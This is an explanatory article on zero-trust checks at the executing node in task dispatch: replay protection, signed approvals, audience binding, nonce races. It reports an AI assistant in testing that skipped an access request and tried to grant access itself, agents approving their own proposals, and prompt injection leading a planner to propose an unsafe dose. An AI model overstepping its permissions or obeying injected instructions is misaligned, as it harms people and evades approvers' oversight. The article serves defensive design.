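# Zero-Trust Verification in Distributed Task Dispatch: Nonces, Payload Hashes and Approvals Checked by the Executing Node

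## What are the parts of a dispatched task, and what does zero trust ask of them?

In distributed task dispatch, one program hands out jobs and other machines carry them out. Cloud services use it to run batch jobs, software companies to build and test code, and AI systems increasingly to act on machines other than the one they run on. Under zero-trust verification, the machine carrying out a job first checks for itself that the job is new, that nobody has altered it, and that someone entitled to approve it has done so. Traditionally, the machine instead accepts any job that arrives from the right part of the network.

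### From proposal to effect

An AI planner in an automated chemistry laboratory might design an experiment that needs 5 ml of acid from pump 3. The planner can't run the pump itself, so it writes a message proposing the task. This makes it the *requester* (the person, program or AI model that proposes a task). The message goes to a *dispatcher*, which receives tasks and passes them to the machines that run them. Some products call the dispatcher an orchestrator or a gateway.

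Before any acid flows, the dispatcher must show the planner's proposed task to a chemist for approval. She is the *approver*, the person or program entitled to authorise the task. If she agrees, the result is an approval artifact, a signed record that she authorised this task under stated conditions. The dispatcher then sends the task and the record across the laboratory network to the pump's controller, a small computer on the pump. The controller is the *executing node*, the machine that carries out the task and causes its effect. It converts 5 ml into a number of motor steps, turns the motor and reports back.

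The *payload* of the task is everything that determines what the node will do. It includes the command, "dispense 5 ml of acid", and the calibration file that sets how many motor steps the controller uses per millilitre, because changing either one changes the dose. The file is part of the payload even if it has been on the controller for months.

Until the motor turns, the task exists only as messages and files, so people can still correct or withdraw it, which they can't do once acid is in the flask. The last chance for a check to prevent harm is therefore inside the controller, just before the motor starts.

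People often confuse authenticating with authorising. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access. Even if the controller proves that a message came from the dispatcher, it may have no evidence that the chemist agreed to it.

### Four ways for the task to fail

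The task can run twice by accident. Suppose the controller dispenses 5 ml, but its report gets lost. The dispatcher, having received no reply, sends the task again, and the flask ends up with 10 ml. An attacker can deliberately cause the same result by recording the message and resending it later. This is a *replay*, the reuse of a valid message or approval to cause an effect that nobody authorised a second time.

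The dose can change from 5 ml to 50 ml if a program drops the decimal point from "5.0", or if an intruder in the dispatcher edits the number after the chemist has approved it.

The task can reach another pump. Pump 4 has the same model of controller and accepts the same commands, but it draws from a different bottle. It would put the wrong liquid into the flask, even though the action and volume are exactly what the chemist approved.

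A task can also reach the controller without anyone having approved it. A bug in the dispatcher might mark waiting tasks as approved, or a script on another laboratory computer might skip the dispatcher and write to the controller directly.

These failures are independent, which makes the problem awkward. A task can be new, unaltered and at the right pump but have no approval, or it can have a real approval but be running for the third time. A controller that confirms only that a message is well formed and comes from the dispatcher's network address will stop the stray script, unless the script's author faked the address, but it won't stop any of the other failures on the list.

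### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Cryptography offers three tools here, and it is easy to credit one of them with what only another can do.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, the *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits whether the input is one line or a gigabyte. The 2023 edition of the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties that approved hash functions should have. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. So if the chemist's approval contains the payload's digest, the controller can recompute the digest from the payload it received and check that the two match. A match means the content is the same, but the check works reliably only if both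 sides write the data identically, because "5" and "5.0" are the same volume but different bytes. Designers therefore fix a canonical form, a single agreed byte sequence for each piece of data.

A hash involves no secret, though, so anyone who can change the payload in transit can also compute and send a matching digest. The comparison is only as trustworthy as the source from which the controller got the original digest.

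A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender feeds the key and the message into a function that yields a short tag. The receiver, holding the same key, recomputes the tag and compares. The best-known version is HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti designed around an ordinary hash function H. Write K₀ for the key after adjustment to the hash function's block size, M for the message, ‖ for joining two strings and ⊕ for combining them bit by bit. The tag is then

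T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

where ipad and opad are two fixed byte patterns. In words: combine the key with the first pattern, append the message and hash; then combine the key with the second pattern, append that result and hash again.

According to NIST's *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), a draft successor to the existing HMAC standard, a correct tag shows that someone who knows the key made it for this message. Both ends know the key, so the controller could have produced the tag itself, and a log of valid tags could not prove to a third party who ordered 50 ml. If the laboratory gives all its pumps the same key, whoever breaks into pump 7 can also write valid commands for pump 3. Designers of small devices may want to shorten the tag. NIST would allow no fewer than 32 bits, advises a careful risk analysis below 64, and wants a cap on failed attempts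 under each key when tags are shortened.

In a public-key signature scheme, the chemist signs with a private key, perhaps kept on a hardware token, and the controller holds the matching public key, which can only check signatures. In RSA and ECDSA, two NIST-approved schemes, the signer hashes the message and then applies the private key. The verifier hashes the message it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this content. The check needs no secret, so an auditor can repeat it months later, and an intruder who takes over the controller finds no key there that could forge the chemist's approval for other pumps.

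The signature does not show whose key it is. In NIST's example, someone generates a sound key pair, signs a message and claims that the President of the United States signed it. The link between a key and the chemist comes from a certificate issued by an authority that the laboratory trusts, or from a list loaded into the controller. The public key on that list need not be secret, but an attacker who replaces it can sign as the chemist from then on.

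A signature also does not show that an order is current. A signature made on Monday still verifies on Friday, so the signed content needs a nonce, a value that the controller accepts at most once.

NIST warns that a failed signature check permits no inference about whether the data are correct, since a damaged signature on a genuine order fails in the same way as a forgery. The standard leaves the response to each organisation's policy. For an acid pump, the sensible policy is to fail closed, which means refusing the task whenever a check fails or the controller cannot complete it.

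The table below applies the tools to the four failures. It assumes that each tool covers only the command "dispense 5 ml of acid", that the dispatcher holds the MAC key, and that the controller refuses any task without that tool's value.

| Failure | Digest sent with the task | MAC | Chemist's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task runs twice | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A fault on the line turns 5 ml into 50 ml | Caught | Caught | Caught |
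| An intruder in the dispatcher turns 5 ml into 50 ml | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The task reaches another pump | Missed | Caught only if each pump has its own key | Missed |
| Nobody approved the task | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The signature still doesn't show whether a command has been repeated or delivered to the wrong node. The chemist can fix both problems by signing a nonce and the name of pump 3 along with the command. Pump 3 is then the *audience*, the node for which the approval is valid. To *bind* a fact is to include it in the signed content, so that changing the fact invalidates the signature.

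### What zero trust means

The tools don't determine where the checking should happen or who should decide. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is NIST's guidance on those questions for organisations that want to stop relying on a protected network. The term "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of ideas for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" while treating the network as already compromised. Least privilege means each party gets only the access its job requires.

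Rose and colleagues criticize perimeter security, which guards a network's boundary but has few checks inside it. An attacker who gets in can move freely from one machine to the next. In a laboratory built this way, an infected office printer on the same network could send commands to pump 3. Under zero trust, a request from inside the building has to meet the same security requirements as one from outside. Rose and colleagues include actuators, devices that act on the physical world, as well as data among the resources to protect.

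Their text is less strict than the slogan about how often to decide. The definition refers to each request, but one of their seven tenets grants access per session and allows that the evaluation behind it may have taken place only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for someone reading documents but not for a pump, because each command in a session releases more acid, and the chemist's approval of the first 5 ml does not cover the next.

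Rose and colleagues also separate deciding from enforcing. A policy engine decides whether to grant a request. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource, and a policy enforcement point on that path lets the request through or stops it. In the laboratory, the decision comes from the rule that acid needs a chemist's approval and from the chemist's judgement of this task. Verification code in the controller enforces it. The chemist can decide at her desk because the signed approval carries her decision to the controller at the motor.

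Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain why the enforcement point should be close to the resource. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the gate area beyond it is treated as trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and recommend keeping it as small as possible, because a checkpoint cannot apply policy beyond its own position. If the dispatcher is the laboratory's only checkpoint, the zone includes the network, any queue where tasks wait and every program that handles a task on its way to the pump. Putting a checkpoint in the controller shrinks the zone to the controller and the motor.

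They do not require the executing node to verify a task, though doing so applies their principle at the last machine before the task takes effect. Enforcement may run in software on a device, in a gateway in front of the resource or in a shared portal, and most of the guidance concerns connections between users and services.

### Two older principles

The idea behind zero trust is decades older than the term. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information include *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A dispatcher makes this mistake if it stores the word "approved" beside a task and still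 sends the task after the chemist has withdrawn her consent.

The other root is network design. In 1984 Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the ends of a communication system. Checks along the way may improve performance, but they cannot replace the check at the end. They describe a failure at M.I.T., where gateway computers connected several local networks and a checksum protected the data on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes copied. Over time this corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to check them by hand against old printed listings.

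The 50 ml failure is the same problem with the dispatcher in place of the gateway. The links on both sides work correctly, but the number in the dispatcher's memory is wrong. The argument also covers the double dose. A network can suppress duplicates that it creates itself, but when an application times out and resends a request, the network treats it as a new message, and only the application can recognise the duplicate. Receipts have the same weakness. Proof that a message reached the controller is of little use to the planner, which needs confirmation that the task was done. Saltzer and colleagues phrase this confirmation as "I did it", and only the controller can give it.

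They present the argument as a guideline and caution that finding the true ends takes care. The pump's controller, for example, counts motor steps, not millilitres, so with a split tube it could report 5 ml and deliver 3. If the delivered volume is what matters, the end is a balance under the flask, because no check on messages can measure that volume. An intruder also poses a harder problem than a faulty gateway. A plain checksum over the whole file would have exposed the swapped bytes, but an intruder can recompute a checksum, so the final check has to involve a key.

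### Where the trust goes

Zero trust is a slightly misleading name, because a controller that checks every task still depends on things it cannot check. It depends on the chemist keeping her private key secret, on the list of public keys, and on the verification code itself. If someone else generated her key pair, the controller also depends on that party, which, as NIST notes, knows the private key and must not pose as its owner.

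Rose and colleagues treat the policy engine and policy administrator as the key components of the enterprise, and warn that a compromised administrator component could open resources that the rules would otherwise close. A person who can configure the rules can do similar damage, deliberately or by mistake. An attacker with valid stolen credentials can still reach whatever the account's owner could reach. Rose and colleagues also warn that software agents may need only a simple access key where a person would need several proofs of identity, and that an attacker might trick an agent into performing a task that the attacker has no right to perform. For example, an AI planner might read a doctored protocol and propose 50 ml. If the chemist approves the task, every signature on it will verify.

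Verification at the controller lets the laboratory list what it relies on. Under a perimeter, the safety of pump 3 depends on every device inside the boundary, including forgotten ones. With verification at the controller, protection against an unauthorised command depends on the chemist's key, the controller's software, its stored public keys and the few people who may change them. The laboratory can guard, audit and replace each of these. It should start with permission to edit the stored keys, since anyone who has it can add a new key and let its holder authorise commands.

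## Why should a node repeat checks the dispatcher has already made?

A well-built dispatcher already refuses the planner's acid order until the chemist approves it. A second check at the pump is still worth having when it uses evidence that the dispatcher could not have forged. It would be wasted effort if the controller only asked the dispatcher to confirm the order it had just sent.

### The argument against trusting the dispatcher

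A dispatcher is useful because it can command every node, but this also makes a compromised dispatcher more dangerous than a compromised node. In a laboratory with 40 pumps, an intruder who controls the dispatcher can run all 40, while an intruder in one pump's controller can run only that pump.

The dispatcher also handles input from parties the laboratory trusts less than the dispatcher itself. It reads proposals from the planner, job files from scientists' laptops and status reports from the pumps. Each kind of input needs code to interpret it, and a bug in that code can give an outsider access to the dispatcher.

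The dispatcher can fail in two ways. An attacker may compromise it by running code on it or stealing its keys. Or someone may mislead it, so that it works as its programmers intended but sends a command the requester had no right to give. Patching helps against compromise but does little to stop someone from misleading the dispatcher.

The last premise is that a node which obeys the dispatcher inherits all of these failures, except those prevented by limits built into the node. If the controller's firmware never dispenses more than 10 ml an hour, it will reject a 50 ml order whoever sends it. But this limit can't distinguish an approved 5 ml order from an unapproved one. For that, the controller needs proof of the chemist's consent that it can check without trusting the dispatcher.

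### Salt and Kaseya

Attackers have taken over dispatchers before. Salt is open-source software for administering large numbers of servers. A central program, the master, sends commands to programs on the servers, called minions, which usually run with full administrator rights. In spring 2020 security researchers disclosed CVE-2020-11651, and attacks began within days. The flaw let anyone who could reach the master over the network call some of its internal functions without logging in, including one that queued commands for the minions. The genuine master then sent those commands and the minions ran them, so the attacker didn't have to forge anything.

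Kaseya VSA does a similar job for firms that manage other companies' computers. In July 2021 the ransomware group REvil broke into VSA servers and used them to send the managed computers a fake software update that encrypted their files. Kaseya estimated that the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers but as many as 1,500 businesses whose computers those customers managed.

Neither case involved AI, and checking the sender would not have helped in either, since the sender was the real one. If the receiving machines had required an administrator's signature on each command, they would have refused these commands, but only if the dispatcher could not remove the check or swap the stored keys. Both products exist partly to install software and change settings, and a dispatcher that can replace a node's software can do either. The laboratory therefore has to keep the controller's verification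 code and key list where the dispatcher cannot write to them. An AI agent system had its own case in 2026 with CVE-2026-28466, a flaw in how OpenClaw passed approved commands to remote nodes.

### The confused deputy

Someone can misuse a program's authority without taking over the program. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

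Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it a licence to write to files in that directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output destroyed the billing information.

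Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for its own directory, but no way to specify which to use for each file. He found the obvious patches inadequate, because checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning all output to SYSX would block people with legitimate access. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

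Hardy preferred capabilities, which are protected references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for his output file, but he can't give it one for the billing file because he doesn't have one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. This suggests that relabelling an existing system's permissions won't provide the same protection.

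Like the compiler, the laboratory's dispatcher has much more authority than the requesters it acts for, since it can control every pump. If the planner names pump 3 and 50 ml, and the dispatcher sends the order under its own authority, the controller receives the same kind of request that Tymshare's operating system did, from a trusted program for an action that program is allowed to take.

The chemist's signed approval works more like a capability, since one record both names the pump and the dose and authorises them. Unlike a capability, which the operating system protects, an approval can be copied by anyone who sees it, so it also needs a nonce.

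### Whose compromise is enough?

The table compares four designs for pump 3's controller under two assumptions: an approver's signature covers the whole payload, a nonce and the pump's name, and nobody has tampered with the controller's software or stored keys. The second assumption is needed because anyone who can tamper with the software or keys can defeat all four designs.

| What the controller requires | Whose compromise is enough for an unauthorised dose | What an intruder in the dispatcher can do |
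|---|---|---|
| A connection from the laboratory network | Any machine on the network, the dispatcher or the approver | Order any dose |
| The dispatcher's signature | The dispatcher or the approver | Order any dose |
| The approver's signature over the task | The approver | Withhold, delay or reorder approved tasks |
| Signatures from two approvers | Both approvers together | Withhold, delay or reorder approved tasks |

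A controller that trusts only the network or the dispatcher still depends on the approver, because an honest dispatcher forwards whatever she, or anyone with her key, approves. Checking her signature at the controller therefore removes some of the parties the controller must trust without adding any.

The dispatcher's signature shows the controller only who relayed the task. The dispatcher signs whatever is in its memory, including a dose that an intruder has changed. If the message also contains the words "approved by the chemist", the signature shows that the dispatcher made that claim, but not that the claim is true. The signature still keeps out a stray script and gives investigators a reliable log entry.

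A second approver helps only if an attacker has to defeat the two separately. A second chemist who signs on the same infected workstation as the first adds no protection, and neither does a program that approves whatever the first chemist approves. Requiring a second approval also delays tasks, which now have to wait if either approver is away.

### What a dishonest dispatcher can still do

Signing a task doesn't prevent a dispatcher from withholding it. The dispatcher can drop an order for acid, or deliver that order and drop the one for the base that was meant to neutralise the acid.

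The dispatcher can also hold an approved order until Friday, when the flask contains something else. An expiry time in the approval limits the delay, but the dispatcher can still choose when to send the order within that limit.

Reordering tasks can be worse. Suppose the chemist approves 50 ml of water from pump 5, followed by 5 ml of concentrated acid from pump 3. If the dispatcher swaps the two tasks, the water is poured onto concentrated acid, which can make it boil and spit. Each controller will still run its task, because each task is new, unaltered and approved. To prevent this, the approval for the acid has to state a precondition, such as a signed report from pump 5 that the water is in the flask, and pump 3's controller has to check it.

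The dispatcher also carries results back to the chemist, so it can report a successful dose as a failure. If she then approves a replacement, the controller receives a new, valid approval and adds a second dose, leaving 10 ml in the flask. The laboratory can prevent this by having the controller sign its reports and the chemist's software verify the signatures.

Even with all of these powers, the dispatcher can only choose among tasks that the chemist approved. It can't turn 5 ml into 50 ml or invent an order for pump 4.

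### When an AI model plans or dispatches

Everything so far applies to a dispatcher made of ordinary code. Using an AI model to plan or dispatch tasks makes some of these failures more likely.

In January 2026 NIST asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, systems in which a model plans and takes actions by itself. The announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, distinguished between risks from hostile data or a tampered model and the risk that a model does harm without an attacker.

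Hostile data is a problem because a language model takes in both instructions and information as text. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, NIST has run experiments on "hijacking", in which an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions. The doctored protocol that leads the planner to propose 50 ml is an attack of this kind. Like the Tymshare compiler, the planner then uses its own authority to do what a stranger wanted. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at a Washington conference in October that "You can't expect the model to protect itself", and he wanted the controls outside the model (MeriTalk, 2026).

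An agent can also exceed its task with nobody attacking it. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access itself. This is a single anecdote from a test. Vuppala's remedy, which node verification also relies on, is for the receiving system to refuse the call, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

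US agencies now tell developers to plan for such behaviour. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published incident practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices call for controls that assume agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". One of the agencies' examples of an agent out of control is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation, which would cover an unapproved turn of a pump's motor. The agencies exclude actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because they count those as instructed. An investigator needs that distinction, but the controller refuses the unapproved 50 ml in both cases.

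The planner may also propose tasks faster than a chemist can review them. If it proposes one every 10 seconds, it produces 360 an hour, and a chemist who spends a minute on each can review 60. A controller that fails closed will hold back the other 300, which is safe but puts pressure on the chemist to approve tasks without reading them.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, warns that agents running on a person's own computer under that person's account can impersonate them. If the planner runs this way on the chemist's computer, and her signing key is a file there, it may be able to approve its own proposals without the controller being able to tell. Vuppala suggests that a high-risk approval should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key held on a physical device). The tap proves that a person took part, though she might still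 have misread the screen.

### NIST's position and the dispute over human review

NIST began this work in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In the August post, which draws on the public comments, NIST argues that each agent should have its own identity, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent uses an employee's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them took each action.

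NIST is particularly critical of long-lived bearer tokens, which are digital passes that work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copied such a token from the planner could place orders as the planner. NIST recommends credentials that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for a named audience. It also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help narrow the authority at each handover. This is close to what the laboratory needs between planner, dispatcher and pump. However, the post is about identity and access, and it contains no recommendation that the executing machine check an approver's signature over a particular task.

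The evidence for September is second-hand. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage Security, wrote in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that NIST's cybersecurity centre had outlined a project to show how AI agents can be identified, authenticated and authorised in software development. He also mentioned NIST guidance from that month for federal agencies and cloud providers, which emphasised token verification and continuous monitoring. Greatwood wants agencies to give each agent its own identity and only the authority its task needs, and to enforce those limits at machine speed. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but his proposals agree with NIST's August text.

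NIST's language became firmer during the autumn. In August it wrote that "model-only" guardrails, meaning protections inside the model, were "not yet fully equipped" for the new security problems. In October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles with colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's position was now that "guardrails alone are insufficient". (NIST has also begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, because a September executive order requires the term.)

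One of the principles is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. In the laboratory, the planner can propose 50 ml, but a fixed rule outside the planner determines whether the pump moves. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

Officials disagree about how much of the decision-making people should do. MeriTalk reported that at the October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

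Rojas is right about the numbers, as the example of the chemist with 360 proposals an hour shows. But monitoring suits mistakes that people can undo, and a report that pump 3 has released the wrong dose of acid comes too late to prevent it. NIST takes a position between the two men. It accepts that many people regard human approval as fundamental, but warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click "allow" by reflex. Attackers already exploit this weakness by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned course of action in advance, as a possible relief.

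A controller that verifies approvals is compatible with either view, because an approver may be a person or a program. The laboratory could require the chemist's signature for acid and let a simple rule-checking program sign for water. This saves her attention for the doses that could hurt someone, provided that the planner can't influence which liquids need her signature.

### Would a secure dispatcher be enough?

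An engineer might object that the laboratory should just secure the dispatcher. Her team can patch and watch one machine far more closely than 40 small controllers, and any bug in the verification code would be on all 40.

A dispatcher that checks the chemist's signature properly and hasn't been tampered with will stop an unapproved order just as the controller would. Securing the dispatcher makes failures rarer, but a failure can still affect all 40 pumps because they all depend on it.

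Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a given year an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the dispatcher and, independently, a 1% chance of taking over the chemist's key. If the controllers trust the dispatcher's signature, either takeover is enough for the attack to succeed, and the risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. If they verify the chemist's signature instead, the risk is 1%. A dispatcher that could never be taken over would also reduce the risk to 1%, but that is hard to achieve for a machine that has to accept messages from so many others. Requiring signatures from two equally careful approvers would reduce it to 0.01% if their failures were independent, but they rarely would be, because a trick that works on one chemist will often work on her colleague.

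A script that skips the dispatcher and writes straight to the pump also bypasses the dispatcher's security. To stop it, the controller has to check at least the dispatcher's signature. An engineer who agrees to that check has accepted that nodes should verify, and only has to decide whose signature they should verify.

She could instead propose disconnecting the dispatcher at the first sign of trouble. That limits the damage, but it can't undo a dose already given and may not contain a hijacked agent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that isolating one host may not be sufficient when an agent can reach many connected services.

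For some tasks, repeating the dispatcher's checks isn't worth the trouble. If the node switches a lamp on and off, a wrong command does almost no harm, so signed approvals aren't needed. Small devices may also lack the capacity for the checks, in which case a gateway in front of them might run the checks instead.

The dispatcher should still keep its own checks. Pump 3's controller can't detect that pump 7 is about to add acid to the same flask, or that the planner has sent similar requests to thirty other pumps in the past hour. The dispatcher can detect both and reject those tasks before they take up any of the chemist's time.

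## How does a node know that a task is new and meant for it?

The chemist's signature on the acid order remains valid if someone sends the order again, so pump 3's controller must distinguish the first copy from later ones. It must also distinguish its own orders from pump 4's. The two problems are connected because a controller's record of the orders it has run doesn't include its neighbours' orders, so an order that pump 4 has already run would look new to pump 3.

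### Nonces, timestamps, counters and challenges

With a random nonce, the chemist's software picks a random number, say 128 bits long, and includes it in the content she signs. At that length, two approvals will practically never share a number by accident. The controller keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted and refuses any order whose number is already there. This needs no clock and no extra messages, but the list grows for as long as the pump is in use. If the controller deletes an entry, the matching order becomes valid again.

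She can sign a timestamp with the order, and the controller refuses anything older than, for example, 60 seconds. The controller stores nothing, but its clock has to roughly agree with hers, and anyone who copies the order can run it repeatedly until the 60 seconds are up.

A counter needs very little memory. The chemist's software numbers her approvals for pump 3, and the controller stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything that isn't higher. But if approval 8 arrives before approval 7, the controller will never accept 7. IPsec, a standard for protecting network traffic, handles late arrivals by also tracking which of the most recent numbers have arrived. A counter also doesn't make approvals expire, so an unused approval 8 will work until the controller accepts a higher number. If the chemist signs on two computers, they must share one count or use separate keys with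 separate counts.

With a challenge, the controller itself picks the random value. It sends the value to the chemist, she signs it together with the task, and the controller accepts only a value that it issued and has not yet received back. The clocks don't have to agree, since the controller only needs a timer to close unanswered challenges. No other pump issued that value, so no other pump will accept the order. The drawback is a round trip before she signs, so the pump must be online when she approves, and she can't approve a night's work for a pump that is still switched off.

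| Method | What the node stores | Clock | Round trip before signing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nonce alone | Every nonce it has accepted | None | No | The list never stops growing |
| Timestamp alone | Nothing | Must roughly agree with the signer's | No | Unlimited repeats until expiry |
| Counter | Highest number from each signer | None | No | Trouble with late arrivals; no expiry |
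| Challenge | Challenges still open | Local timer | Yes | The node must be online at approval |
| Nonce and timestamp | Recent nonces | Must roughly agree with the signer's | No | Forgetting a nonce too early allows a replay |

A nonce and a timestamp work well together because the nonce stops an order from being repeated while it is valid, and the timestamp lets the controller delete nonces whose orders have expired.

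### How long to keep a nonce

Write t for the time at which the chemist signs, W for how long the order is valid, and e for the largest clock difference the controller tolerates. If the controller's clock is e behind hers, an order that arrives immediately seems to come from the future, so the controller has to accept it from t − e. If its clock is e ahead, an order that is just about to expire seems e too old, so the controller has to accept it until t + W + e. By the controller's own clock, the order is acceptable for

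(t + W + e) − (t − e) = W + 2e.

The controller might accept an order at the start of that period, so it must store the order's nonce for W + 2e afterwards. With W = 60 seconds and e = 5 seconds, that is 70 seconds. If it stored nonces for only 60 seconds, the nonce of an order accepted at t − 5 would expire at t + 55, and the controller would accept a copy of the order from then until t + 65.

The controller can also store the time when the order stops being acceptable, t + W + e, and delete the nonce then. This avoids keeping nonces from late arrivals longer than necessary. Chio, software that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run, takes a similar approach in its source file *execution_nonce.rs*. The code issues a signed nonce for each permitted call, valid for 30 seconds by default. When a call uses its nonce, the code passes the signed expiry time to the store, and permanent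 stores must keep the record at least until then.

A store can also drop a nonce too early because it runs out of room. Chio's default in-memory store holds 16,384 nonces and drops the oldest when it is full. With a 30-second validity period, that is enough for about 546 calls a second. If calls arrive faster than that for long enough, the store drops nonces that are still valid, and the matching calls could run twice. A safer store refuses new tasks when it is full. The laboratory is unlikely to fill its store. A chemist who reviews 60 orders an hour produces only about 60 nonces in that time, so even a one-hour validity period needs very little memory.

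### When two copies arrive together

Suppose the controller looks up the nonce in its list, doesn't find it, adds it and starts the motor. If two copies of the task arrive a millisecond apart and separate threads handle them, both threads may check the list before either adds the nonce. Both then start the motor, and the flask gets 10 ml. Afterwards the list contains the nonce once, as it would if nothing had gone wrong.

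The remedy is an *atomic check-and-set*, an indivisible operation that adds the nonce if it is absent and reports whether it did. Only one thread gets the result "added", however many copies arrive. A database can do this with a column that does not allow duplicate values. A program on a single machine can put a lock around the look-up and the write, as Chio's in-memory store does.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found this race in x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase released in May 2025. An AI agent requests something from a web server, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* shows that a server which doesn't atomically record the payment before delivering will deliver once for every copy of the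 paid request it receives. On one live service, the researchers got 248 deliveries for a single payment.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of race condition in official x402 software kits. They attribute it to the kits rather than the protocol, because a kit could follow the same specification without the flaw. Later reports from production systems also described the race condition.

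The x402 payment system already had a nonce check. On Ethereum-style blockchains, the token contract records each payment's nonce and moves the money only once. This keeps the buyer from paying twice, but the seller's server is a different machine and can still deliver twice. By the end-to-end argument, the machine that causes the effect has to keep the record, so pump 3's controller needs its own list of used nonces even if the dispatcher removes duplicates from its queue.

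As a defence, Li and colleagues propose that the server claim each payment before delivering, refuse payments dated more than W before or after the present, and keep the claim for longer than W. But a payment dated W ahead of the server's clock remains acceptable for 2W, so if the server times the claim from first use, it should keep the claim for 2W.

### One approval, forty pumps

Now suppose every pump has a perfect nonce list, but the approval doesn't name a pump. An intruder in the dispatcher sends the chemist's 5 ml approval to all 40 pumps. Each controller checks its own list, doesn't find the nonce and dispenses 5 ml, for a total of 200 ml. The agent system OpenClaw had a weakness of this kind, which a later section describes.

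If the pumps shared one list of used nonces, every order would need a network request to the shared store, and the pumps would have to stop whenever the store was unreachable. An intruder in pump 7's controller could also block pump 3's orders by marking their nonces as used. Li and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on an x402 test network, where an observer submitted someone else's payment authorisation before the legitimate facilitator could. The payment went through, but the server still refused the buyer's request.

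A simpler method is to name the audience, here pump 3, in the signed content. Each controller then compares that name with its own, which requires no network and no record of earlier orders, and 39 of the 40 controllers refuse the order. Pump 3 uses its own list to detect repeats.

The signature has to cover the name of the task or item it authorizes. In the x402 payment protocol, the signed message covers the seller, the amount, the nonce and the expiry time, but not the item. Ling and colleagues showed that a buyer can sign a payment for one item and use it to get another at the same price. The official Java kit compared the requested item with a name in the message, but the buyer could change that name to match because its field was unsigned.

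Sometimes a laboratory wants to approve "5 ml from whichever acid pump is free". Every acid pump is then a valid audience, and the problem of separate lists returns. Either the pumps share a list, or the dispatcher picks a pump before the chemist signs. Picking the pump first is usually better because the chemist also sees which bottle the acid will come from.

### Honest retries

Most repeated messages in a working system are retries after a lost report, not attacks. A strict nonce check refuses the second copy, which protects the flask but doesn't tell the dispatcher what happened. "Already used" could mean that the dose succeeded, that the motor jammed, or that someone else used the approval first.

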